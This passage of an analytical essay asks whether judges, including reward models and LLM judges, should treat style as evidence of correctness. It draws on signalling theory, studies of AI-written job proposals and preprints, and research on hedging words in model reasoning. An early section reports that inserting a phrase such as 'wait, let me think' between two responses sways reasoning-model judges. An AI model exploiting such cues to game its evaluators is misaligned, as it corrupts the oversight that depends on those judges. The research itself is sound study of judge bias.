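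Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared models with people directly. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite responses to strengthen it, then rewrite them again to remove it, so both responses in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers took the majority view.

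Reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation with people's preferences was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model, so people slightly disliked features that the model tended to score highly. But these results measure preferences, and people may be wrong about which answer is correct. Vagueness also isn't purely stylistic, since a vague answer makes different claims from a specific one.

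Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models trained to reason at length before answering tended to favour the second of two responses. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the human label 85% of the time when the human-preferred response came second and 60% when it came first. The researchers suspected that the models treated earlier text as reasoning and later text as a considered conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses, and judges from the DeepSeek family favoured the second response even more.

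"Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models" reports that phrases imitating reflection, such as "wait, let me think", can sway a model's choice between two responses, an effect called superficial reflection bias. The phrase belonged to neither response, so it couldn't have been evidence for either. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a specialised reasoning model, behaved similarly, so training to reason may not be the cause. The experiment used only preference data. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, DeepSeek-R1 was right 97% of the time normally and 96% when the correct option came last. A model that can work out the answer seems to rely little on such cues.

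*Style Wins, Substance Loses* introduces SciStyleBench, which tests whether judges of research ideas can ignore style and still recognise substance. The researchers took ideas from 600 papers and made 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for instance by adding grand claims about the future. Others removed supporting detail, introduced a logical flaw or added real substance.

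Four general-purpose models changed their scores by an average of 0.566 points when only the style changed. The effect was largest for clarity, which is partly a matter of presentation. The judges gave the better idea a higher score in only 50.4% of pairs that differed in substance, and in 55.4% of pairs that set a strong, plainly written idea against a weak one presented persuasively. Ties counted as failures, so these figures don't show that the judges were guessing. The judges also differed widely. With no background reading, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the strong, plain idea 94% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 1%.

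A judge can be nearly unaffected by style and still fail to recognize better content, as OpenReviewer shows. When the researchers gave it abstracts from the same field, changes in style moved its scores by only 0.078 points, but it never scored the better idea higher because it gave nearly everything the same score.

### A smaller weight or none

Defenders of the evidential view can reply that a judge that gives a cue too much weight should give it less weight, not none. The arithmetic often supports them. In the example of 1,000 answers, a careful answer has a 75% chance of being correct and a careless one has a 33% chance, but a judge that ignores presentation assigns 60% to both. A judge that gives presentation twice the proper weight, by squaring each likelihood ratio, assigns 86% and 14%, which has a lower average squared error than assigning 60% to every answer. With three times the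 proper weight, the judge assigns 92% and 5%, which has a higher average squared error than ignoring presentation.

An attempt to repair reward models also supports the reply. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse response had more of an unwanted feature, to teach the models not to reward it. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But the added training overcorrected for two features. Disagreement rose for sycophancy, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting, which the models had already favoured about as often as people did.

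The case for judging content alone is stronger when nobody knows how much weight presentation should get. In the example, a judge that can't check anything gains 120 correct verdicts per 1,000 with the first generator by following presentation instead of accepting every answer. With the second generator, which presents its wrong answers more carefully, the same policy loses 280. If these are the only two possibilities, the judge should follow presentation only if it is more than 70% sure it has the first generator. A judge that can catch half of the wrong answers gains nothing by following presentation, at least when deciding which answers to accept.

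Yudkowsky himself gives authority a little weight. He says people should give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than to the same statement from him, because Jaynes's fifty more years of experience should count for something. But a stronger argument can easily outweigh this advantage, and Yudkowsky mentions that he has a minor erratum in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

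## The case that it depends on whether authors adapt to the judge

In the example of 1,000 answers, where careful presentation had a likelihood ratio of 2, nobody was writing for the judge. But if authors gain from having their answers accepted and learn that the judge prefers careful presentation, those with wrong answers have a reason to present them carefully too. On the incentive view, a cue's reliability therefore depends on how hard it is to fake and whether authors gain by faking it.

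Defenders of the evidential view want the judge to relearn the ratio for each new group of authors, but the judge's own policy partly determines the ratio. If the judge measures it and then starts rewarding careful answers, the measurement may no longer hold.

### When wrong answers become careful

Suppose authors switch a share m of the 240 careless wrong answers to careful presentation and change nothing else. The likelihood ratio of careful presentation is then 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.6m).

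| m | Careful answers that are correct | Careless answers that are correct | Likelihood ratio of careful presentation | Right verdicts if the judge accepts only careful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 33% | 2 | 720 |
| 1/2 | 63% | 50% | 1.14 | 600 |
| 2/3 | 60% | 60% | 1 | 560 |
| 1 | 55% | 100% | 0.8 | 480 |

At m = 2/3, presentation is not evidence either way. At m = 1, a careful answer is less likely to be correct than an answer picked at random, and every careless answer is correct. A judge that still rejects careless answers then rejects 120 correct answers and no incorrect ones.

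The judge stops benefiting from the cue well before it becomes uninformative. At m = 1/2, a careful answer is still somewhat more likely to be correct than a careless one, but accepting only careful answers gives 600 right verdicts, the same as accepting every answer.

The reversal at m = 1 occurs because only wrong answers change. If carelessly presented correct answers became careful at the same rate as carelessly presented wrong ones, the ratio would fall towards 1 but never below it. A cue reverses only if weak authors adopt it more readily than strong ones, which might happen because authors with good content feel less need to polish its presentation.

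### Why the cost of faking has to differ

A cue that anyone can copy can remain informative, and the standard explanation comes from the economics of hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers employers who can observe applicants' education but not how productive they will be. He calls attributes signals if applicants can change them and indices if they can't, as with age. His critical assumption is that a signal costs less for more productive applicants. If it doesn't, all applicants respond to employers' wage offers in the same way, and the signal doesn't distinguish them.

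In his example, half-hearted and able workers might be imagined as two groups with productivities of 1 and 2. Getting y units of education costs the first group y and the second y/2, and education has no effect on productivity. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group will stay uneducated if

1 > 2 − y*, so y* > 1

and the more productive group will get the education if

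2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* < 2

If the requirement is 1.5 units of education, a worker of either type who ignores it ends up with 1. Meeting it would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive worker with 1.25, so only the more productive workers get the education. Spence calls this an equilibrium because the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive leads to behaviour that confirms it.

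A technology that made education cheaper wouldn't necessarily destroy the signal. If both groups' costs fell to a third, everyone would meet the requirement of 1.5 units, but the employer could separate the groups again by asking for between 3 and 6. But if the technology made the two groups' costs equal, no requirement would separate them. Language models come close to doing this for presentation, since they can tidy a wrong answer as easily as a correct one. A judge also can't keep raising the standard, because an answer can only be so tidy. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) similarly describe job applications and business pitches as informative insofar as they take differential knowledge and effort to produce.

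Spence notes that applicants needn't think of themselves as signalling. Authors can likewise adapt to a judge without intending to deceive. A student may write neatly because neat work has earned better marks, and training a model against a judge can similarly lead it to adopt a style that scores well.

An informative signal can also be wasteful. If Spence's two groups were equally large and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone 1.5. When the employer requires 1.5 units of education for the higher wage, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones get 1.25 after paying for their education, so both groups are worse off. Similarly, if a style cue takes effort to produce, a judge that relies on it may be making correct authors do work that doesn't improve their answers.

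### Judging as a game between two players

Spence's employer learns from experience. A judge might instead anticipate how authors will respond, which is the problem that Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule f that accepts some inputs, scored +1, and rejects others, scored −1. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and may change an input x to Δ(x) at a cost c. Contestant's payoff is

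f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

Jury wants its verdict on the changed input to match the original input's true label. Going from rejection to acceptance raises Contestant's payoff by 2, so Contestant changes a rejected input only if making the change lowers that payoff by less than 2.

Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with the number of books in a child's home, which is highly correlated with success at school. If a school chose pupils by this number, parents could fill an attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants children from homes that originally had more than 100 books, and parents will buy up to 49 more to get a child admitted. If the school requires 100 books, it will admit children from homes that started with more than 50. If it requires 150, it will admit exactly the children it wants, but families that started with 101 to 149 books will have to buy more.

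This solution works because faking costs more for families further from the requirement. When presentation can only be careful or careless, the judge has no higher requirement to set. Suppose acceptance is worth more to authors than the effort of tidying an answer. If the judge commits itself to rejecting careless answers and only authors with wrong answers respond by tidying, it will be right 480 times. If those with correct answers respond too, it will accept everything and be right 600 times. The judge keeps its original 720 only if tidying takes more effort than acceptance is worth.

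A judge that keeps revising its rule does no better in the long run. While authors have tidied fewer than half of the careless wrong answers, the judge gains by rejecting careless answers, which gives more authors a reason to tidy. Once they have tidied more than half, the judge does better by accepting careless answers too, and authors no longer gain by tidying. The two sides balance only when exactly half have been tidied (m = 1/2). Presentation is then still weak evidence, but the judge is right only 600 times.

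Hardt and colleagues connect gaming with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a goal. Judges sometimes keep their rules secret for this reason, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because details may leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its verdicts.

### Gaming and improvement

Jury's score depends on the inputs Contestant started with, so the game treats every change as an attempt to win an undeserved verdict. But authors may respond to a judge by writing better answers. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish the two responses by their effects. Gaming changes the verdict but not the quality the judge is trying to assess, whereas improvement changes both. They measure the improvement that a rule f encourages as

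I(f) = average quality after people respond to f − average quality before

Their example is a company that favours software engineers who have contributed to open-source projects. If skilled engineers contribute more but contributing doesn't increase skill, applicants who contribute to get hired are gaming the rule. If contributing teaches them to program better, they are improving. The company would see the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

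Even a cue that has no effect on quality can encourage improvement. In another of their examples, a feature X affects quality Y, which in turn affects a cue Z, and the judge rewards only Z. Suppose that raising X by a and Z by b costs

½(1.25a² − ab + b²)

The term −ab means that raising a and b together takes less effort. People who want the highest Z minus effort will choose a = 0.5 and b = 1.25, so average quality rises by 0.5. Without that term, they would choose a = 0 and b = 1, and average quality would stay the same.

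Something similar could happen with answers if laying out a calculation neatly helped the author notice a mistake. Suppose all 240 careless wrong answers adopt careful presentation and half become correct as a result. Readers are better off, because there are now 720 correct answers instead of 600. But the judge can no longer treat careful presentation as a sign of correctness. It is still weak evidence against correctness, since only 68% of careful answers are correct, compared with 72% of all answers.

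A judge that rewards written-out steps might lead a generator to reason better, since Cobbe and colleagues' model succeeded far more often when it wrote steps before its final answer. But it might equally lead the generator to add steps that play no part in producing the answer. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires solving a causal inference problem, so a judge can't predict which will happen from the correlation between steps and correctness alone.

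### Scientific papers after writing became cheap

Language models made polished writing easy to produce, which allowed a large-scale test of the incentive view. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from three repositories that together cover much of the natural and social sciences.

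To find papers written with a language model's help, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They then looked for the same word patterns in later abstracts. They measured writing complexity by reversing the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word. As a proxy for quality, they recorded whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

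More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no detected help from a model, but with a lower chance among papers with detected help. The researchers found this reversal in all three repositories, and they found the same reversal for promotional language. They also found it in a separate set of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores instead of publication.

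The reversal is more specific than the one in the running example, because it holds among papers written with a model's help. If readers can't tell which papers those are, complex writing could be evidence for quality, against it, or neither, depending on how many authors used a model.

Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models caused the reversal. Authors who chose to use them may have differed from those who didn't. The researchers also checked only abstracts for machine-written text, and their method probably missed text that authors had edited heavily. Publication also depends on reviewers, who may have marked papers down for sounding machine-written. If so, part of the reversal reflects reviewers' dislike of the style rather than weaker research. All the papers also predate models that reason at length before answering.

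The study also suggests that the old cue partly measured fluency in English. Authors who started using language models then posted more papers. The increase was between 43% and 89%, depending on the repository, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and between 24% and 46% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. If writing good English had taken the first group more effort, Spence's condition held only loosely, because the effort depended on an author's first language as well as the quality of the research. Some authors who adapted were therefore removing an unfair disadvantage.

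### Job applications after writing became cheap

Researchers can observe more of the process on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a written proposal. In April 2023, the site gave workers on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a proposal in one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored how well proposals were tailored to the job, giving 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine criteria. Five criteria were specific to the job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and these counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone. A worker who had sent an almost identical proposal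 elsewhere got no credit for the five job-specific criteria.

Tailoring is partly a matter of content, because a tailored proposal makes different claims from a generic one. But employers seem to have valued it mainly as a sign of effort. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $25.67 less, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers put no detectable value on the four general criteria, so polish alone seems to have mattered little even before ChatGPT. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

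In Galdin and Silbert's main later sample, taken after March 2024, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring was worth only $14.85 more to employers. Scores varied more than before, so a standard deviation was now a larger difference, and a difference of the earlier size was worth less than $10. Employers still paid something for tailoring, although it had apparently stopped predicting performance. Before ChatGPT, each extra point on the 18-point scale went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the hired worker would finish with five stars. Afterwards the estimate was almost exactly zero. It rests on only 1,659 hires but is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

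Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer were less tailored. A worker could now get a high score with one click, so a high score was no longer evidence of effort.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined 5.8 million bids on the same site between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by the overlap in words between a cover letter and the job description, giving rarer words more weight. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it most helped workers who had previously written generic letters. After the tool's introduction, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

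Workers used the tool for only 16.8% of letters, but the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% even in letters written without it, compared with 70% in letters written with it. Workers who still tailored their own letters therefore got less credit for it, although some may have used other AI tools that the researchers couldn't observe. Employers who had hired on the site before reduced the weight they gave tailoring by about half, compared with just over a quarter for those who hadn't.

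Callbacks show how employers used the cue, but not whether they were right to use it. Galdin and Silbert's job ratings are better evidence of whether they were right, although the ratings exist only for workers who were hired.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the harm by fitting a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT and simulating what would happen if proposals revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This was partly because abler workers tended to have higher costs, so they did worse when employers relied more on price. Average wages also fell by 5%.

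These effects are simulated, and Cui and colleagues found no discernible change in hiring rates, job completion or winning bids. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Cui and colleagues followed the market for only about five months after the tool was introduced, when tailoring still had some influence on callbacks. The simulation removed that influence entirely, and even then the share of jobs filled fell only slightly. Hiring totals can also stay the same while employers choose different workers.

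### What employers and readers used instead

Employers on Freelancer.com came to rely more on workers' records. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews on the site, became 22% stronger. In Galdin and Silbert's data, employers valued a one-standard-deviation better reputation as much as a bid about $28 lower before ChatGPT and $46 lower in the later period. A record of completed jobs is harder to fake than a letter because a worker can't produce one in a single click.

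But a record may be a poor substitute for what employers lost. Galdin and Silbert estimated that the characteristics employers could observe, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. Relying on records also favours established workers over newcomers, who have none.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that journal editors and reviewers may similarly fall back on authors' pedigree and institutions, which would undo some of the benefit language models bring to outsiders. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with an economic model. In the model, readers trust authors with high reputations, check those in the middle and ignore the rest. As writing gets easier, more papers compete for the same attention, so readers give up more by checking any one of them.

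Judges can also collect evidence that is harder to fake. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live interviews and tests, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. A professor writing in Knowledge at Wharton argues that recommendation letters will keep their value even if AI helps write them, because recommenders risk their own reputations.

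A judge who learns which writers used a model can sometimes treat good writing as evidence again. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. When recruiters learned that applicants were using these models, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves, but this helps only when recruiters can tell which letters those are.

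### Costly cues and authors who don't adapt

One objection to the incentive view is that some cues take everyone a lot of effort to fake, so a judge can trust them even when authors want to please it. This is true if the effort outweighs what authors would gain, because then the only authors who show the cue will have it for other reasons, as the careful authors did in the original example. But if faking takes everyone the same effort and the stakes rise until acceptance is worth more than that effort, every author who lacks the cue will fake it.

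A cue is more secure if it is easy for authors with good content to produce and hard for the rest. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can't easily remove a link to harmful software, because the message would lose its purpose, while an honest writer has no such link to remove. Passing tests the author hasn't seen is a comparable cue for a program. Someone with a correct program can pass without extra work, while someone with an incorrect one would have to fix it. But such tests check the content, so they give little support to relying on style.

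Another objection is that authors often don't adapt. About 35% of the workers who had access to Freelancer.com's tool never tried it. Authors may not know what a judge rewards, or may have written their answers before the judge existed. Some have no reason to mislead it. Galdin and Silbert distinguish writing to persuade from writing to inform. They suggest that writing that takes little effort could improve hiring where jobs are easier to get, because workers could use it to explain which kinds of work they want.

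The incentive view is consistent with all this, since it recommends using style cues where authors don't adapt. But it is hard to know how many have adapted. If 17% of the careless wrong answers in the running example became careful, roughly the same as the share of letters written with the site's tool, a careful answer would still be correct 71% of the time. A judge that accepts only careful answers gets 720 − 240m right verdicts, where m is the share of careless wrong answers that became careful, compared with 600 for accepting everything. If it can't check any content, it should therefore reject careless answers only when it expects m to be below one half. Past data can't establish whether m will be that low if the judge's own rule gives authors their reason to change.

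## How well style predicts correctness, and how this changes with stronger models

The dispute between the three views depends partly on how well style predicts correctness when authors aren't adapting to the judge. Several studies have measured this in the written reasoning of language models. Most of the models had finished training before the researchers chose which features to count, so those models could not have adapted to the test. Hesitant wording is a sign of error, but usually a weak one, and it predicts error partly because it tracks how hard the question is. Other studies show that verifiers miss more errors as generators improve.

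### Words that accompany wrong answers

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote before answering. Each model correctly answered about 70% of 4,428 problems from Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and about 9% of 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark covering many subjects.

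For each common word, one study divided the accuracy of the responses containing it by the model's average accuracy. "Guess", "stuck" and "hard" were among the strongest signs of error. When DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on an Omni-MATH problem contained "guess", its accuracy was 0.42 times its average, or about 30% instead of 72.5%. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.17. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy was about 55% when the word appeared, compared with an average of 69%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.55. No word was an equally good sign of correctness. Only "so" was associated with above-average accuracy for both models on both benchmarks, and the researchers attributed that to chance.

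They also measured hedging, as the share of sentences containing an expression such as "might", "perhaps" or "it seems that". These are its correlations with correctness:

| | Omni-MATH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.14 | −0.04 |

Answers with more hedging tended to be less accurate in every case, although the −0.04 correlation could easily be due to chance. Even the strongest correlation means hedging accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness (0.24 squared). Part of the drop between the benchmarks occurs because correlations shrink when one outcome is rare. But the correlations on Humanity's Last Exam are weaker than the values of about −0.15 and −0.09 that would be expected if hedging had separated right from wrong answers equally well on both benchmarks.

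A weak cue can still predict correctness better than a model's own reported confidence. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tested a rule that calls an answer wrong if its reasoning contains any of the five words most associated with wrong answers. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the rule scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam. The confidence that models reported in their answers scored only 0.065 and 0.085. But the researchers picked the words by looking at both benchmarks, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse on new questions.

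The pattern is similar for hedges in the answer itself. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so a hedge has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 for correctness. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time. The absence of a hedge was almost no evidence that an answer was correct, since 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong, compared with about 44% of all answers.

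The study summarises this with AUROC, the chance that a cue ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half. A useless cue scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Hedging scored 0.56. *CoRA* (2026) likewise reports scores mostly between 0.50 and 0.60 for predicting correctness from surface features of the reasoning on medical and elementary science questions. The features worked better on mathematics, and better again after training meant to bring a model's confidence into line with its reasoning. For Qwen2.5, that training raised the mathematics score from 0.592 to 0.741. How well style predicts correctness therefore depends partly on how developers train the model.

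The classroom study in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* got better results from short justifications by GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A classifier trained on the words in these justifications could tell whether a model's label was correct 81% of the time. Judging by the paper's other figures, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 54% of the time. But the classifier used content as well as style. For example, the word "verbatim" in a justification was one of its best signs that a teacher was restating a student's words, and that word describes what the teacher did.

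The classifier also worked better on some models than others. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3 but 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that wrong justifications look more like correct ones as models write more fluently. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because F1 also depends on how often each model was right.

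### "Wait" and the effect of training

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) looked at how models begin each new paragraph of their reasoning. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the average probability of beginning with "Wait" was 25.8% in reasoning that led to a wrong answer and 15.4% in reasoning that led to a correct one. For "Therefore", the average was 1.6% in reasoning that led to a wrong answer and 4.1% in reasoning that led to a correct one.

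Some words predicted correctness in one model and error in another. For example, beginning a paragraph with "The" was a sign of correctness in this model but a sign of error in QwQ-32B, although the two probably share a base model. Nearly the same words predicted correctness and error across three models of different sizes that had the same kind of training. A judge who has measured a cue in one model therefore has some reason to trust it in a larger model trained the same way, but much less reason to trust it in one trained differently.

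The same word can also be a better sign of progress in one model than in another. Hwang and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct answer as the reasoning went on, and found that it usually rose in one sudden jump. In a model trained on about 800,000 examples, a "wait" before the jump was about four times as likely to precede a large rise as in s1.1-32B, which was trained on about 1,000. Yet s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about one and a half times as often before the jump. It had learned to write the word more fully than it had learned to reconsider effectively.

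### Length and tone

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that the length of a model's reasoning predicted correctness on only one of their benchmarks, Omni-MATH. Accuracy there fell by an average of 6.2% for every extra 1,000 words of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy stayed low whatever the length. The researchers concluded that length predicts correctness only for problems that are within a model's abilities but still give it trouble. If so, length could begin to predict correctness on a hard benchmark once a stronger model can solve a fair share of it, and stop doing so once the model solves nearly all of it.

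One study measured tone by having another model rate the most positive and most negative moments in each piece of reasoning. Accuracy on Omni-MATH was highest when the tone was steady or rose slightly, but tone and accuracy showed no pattern on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tone tended to become more positive as its reasoning went on and DeepSeek-R1's slightly more negative, yet their accuracy was similar. A judge comparing the two models' answers by tone would therefore mostly be identifying which model wrote them.

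These results concern words, length and tone. They don't show how well a tidy layout, like the careful presentation in the running example, predicts whether a model's answer is correct.

### When hard questions produce both the style and the error

A hard question makes a model more likely to hesitate and more likely to be wrong. Hesitation could therefore predict errors even if, on any given question, hesitant answers were right as often as confident ones.

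Suppose the generator answers 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy questions right and 30% of the hard ones. It sounds hesitant in 10% of its answers to easy questions and 50% of its answers to hard ones. Within each group, right and wrong answers are equally likely to sound hesitant.

| | Hesitant and correct | Hesitant and wrong | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong |
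|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 45 | 5 | 405 | 45 |
| Hard questions | 75 | 175 | 75 | 175 |
| All questions | 120 | 180 | 480 | 220 |

Over all questions, hesitation appears in 20% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.44. That is about the same as the ratio for hedging in *Wrong with Confidence*. But the ratio for hesitation is exactly 1 within both the easy questions and the hard ones.

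Whether this matters depends on what the judge is doing. A judge that can't tell easy questions from hard ones gets 660 verdicts right by rejecting hesitant answers, compared with 600 by accepting everything. It would also benefit from checking the hesitant answers first. But a judge choosing between several answers to the same question would gain nothing by picking the most confident one. And if the judge can see which questions are hard, it can get 800 verdicts right by accepting the answers to easy ones and rejecting the rest, and hesitation then adds no further evidence about whether an answer is correct.

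Real models behave at least partly like this. In a typical piece of reasoning, about 10% of sentences contained a hedge on Omni-MATH, compared with about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues warn that the words they identified may simply be more common around harder problems. Their list of the 25 worst words supports the warning, because it includes "four", "per" and "positions", which express no doubt and probably mark kinds of problem that the models found difficult. Both models did much worse at discrete mathematics, which includes counting arrangements, than at algebra.

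Some questions in *Wrong with Confidence* omitted information needed to know what they referred to. Models hedged 16.4% of their correct answers to these incomplete questions, twice the rate for correct answers to complete ones. They hedged wrong answers only slightly more often when the question was incomplete. The likelihood ratio of a hedge was therefore 0.37 on complete questions and 0.60 on incomplete ones. Hedging was weaker evidence of a wrong answer on the incomplete questions, where more of the answers were guesses.

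An experiment by Hwang and colleagues also suggests that hesitant words are often a response to difficulty. They prevented models from using the words most associated with wrong answers, such as "wait" and "alternatively". Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% in the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and from 74.7% to 70.1% in QwQ-32B. Only s1.1-32B improved, by one percentage point. If the words had been causing the errors, accuracy should have risen in the other two models as well. There, the words seem to have helped prevent errors, perhaps because the models wrote them when they noticed a problem.

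### Comparing answers to the same question

Sampling many answers to each question and comparing the right ones with the wrong ones removes the effect of difficulty. Jose (2025) did this for legibility in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Some models write reasoning that barely resembles language, with unrelated names and fragments of words in the middle of a chemistry problem. Jose tested 14 models on graduate-level science questions, used a language model to grade the legibility of their reasoning, and found that reasoning models wrote less legibly on harder questions.

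Jose then sampled 100 answers to each question from one model, QwQ. The correlation between legibility and correctness was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged 0.061. Legibility varied with the difficulty of the question, but among answers to the same question it barely predicted which were correct.

The link may be somewhat stronger than measured, because random errors in grading would push the correlation towards zero. A reader who tried to extend the work reported that different grading models gave inconsistent scores, and suspected that they marked down passages in Chinese even when these made sense. The same reader found that QwQ was correct more often when its reasoning was less legible, but this link disappeared after controlling for length.

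Hedging still seems to be some evidence of error when comparing answers to the same question. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 answers per question from reasoning models and left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. Wrong answers were longer on average than correct ones. In the two models whose wording the researchers examined, wrong answers also contained more hedges and more words such as "wait" and "however" for their length. Difficulty can't explain these differences, because the comparisons were between answers to the same question. General-purpose models, which had no special training in reasoning, mostly showed no clear difference in length.

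Wang and colleagues report average differences, so it isn't clear how often the less hesitant of two answers is correct. They also trained a classifier to predict correctness from hesitant wording, with F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86. But that test pooled answers to different questions, so the classifier could have benefited from differences in how hard the questions were.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) used regressions to control for the question, the model and the length of the reasoning. On H-ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, models still hedged more when they were wrong. On a second task, the estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out no effect. More varied vocabulary was associated with wrong answers on the puzzles but with correct answers on the second task.

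Such cues are useful to a judge only if they help it choose correct answers. Hwang and colleagues had three models attempt each of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition 32 times, and took each model's most common answer. They then repeated the vote without the fifth of attempts whose wording looked least promising. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 70.0% for QwQ-32B, a gain of two problems, and from 53.3% to 56.7% for s1.1-32B, a gain of one. The third model stayed at 60.0%. Style helped a little at most, and 30 problems are too few to be sure that it helped at all.

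### Cues that follow confidence

Even within one question, hesitant wording may show how confident a model is but not whether it is right. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to separate confidence from accuracy, using nine models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They defined confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option after it finished reasoning. They used one regression to look for phrases that predicted confidence and another to look for phrases that predicted accuracy.

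The phrases associated with a model's confidence overlapped little with those that predicted its accuracy. In one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, "really stuck" went with much lower confidence but had no weight in predicting accuracy. In another model, "wait" went with higher confidence. The same phrase could go with high confidence in one model and low confidence in another, so readers can't assume it signals doubt in both.

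The absence of a link with accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears, because the accuracy regression may have been too insensitive to detect cues of the size that other studies found. It gave no weight to most of the phrases that Ozaki and colleagues list, and in one model it gave no weight to any of them.

The researchers also told models to avoid the phrases most associated with high confidence, and many models' confidence then matched their accuracy better. Telling models to use the phrases often had a similar effect. In a Qwen3 model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.198 to 0.166 under either instruction. The researchers took the first result as evidence that the phrases affect confidence, but the improvement may have come from adding an instruction of any kind.

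A model's probabilities can contain more information about correctness than its wording seems to. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked five small models' uncertainty about each successive word of their reasoning. They used the shape of that uncertainty over time to predict correctness on grade-school mathematics, with an AUROC of up to 0.807. The method did much worse on a set of logic problems, where it was close to chance for some models. Someone reading the answer can't see these probabilities, so they aren't a style cue, but a judge with access to them may need style less.

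### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

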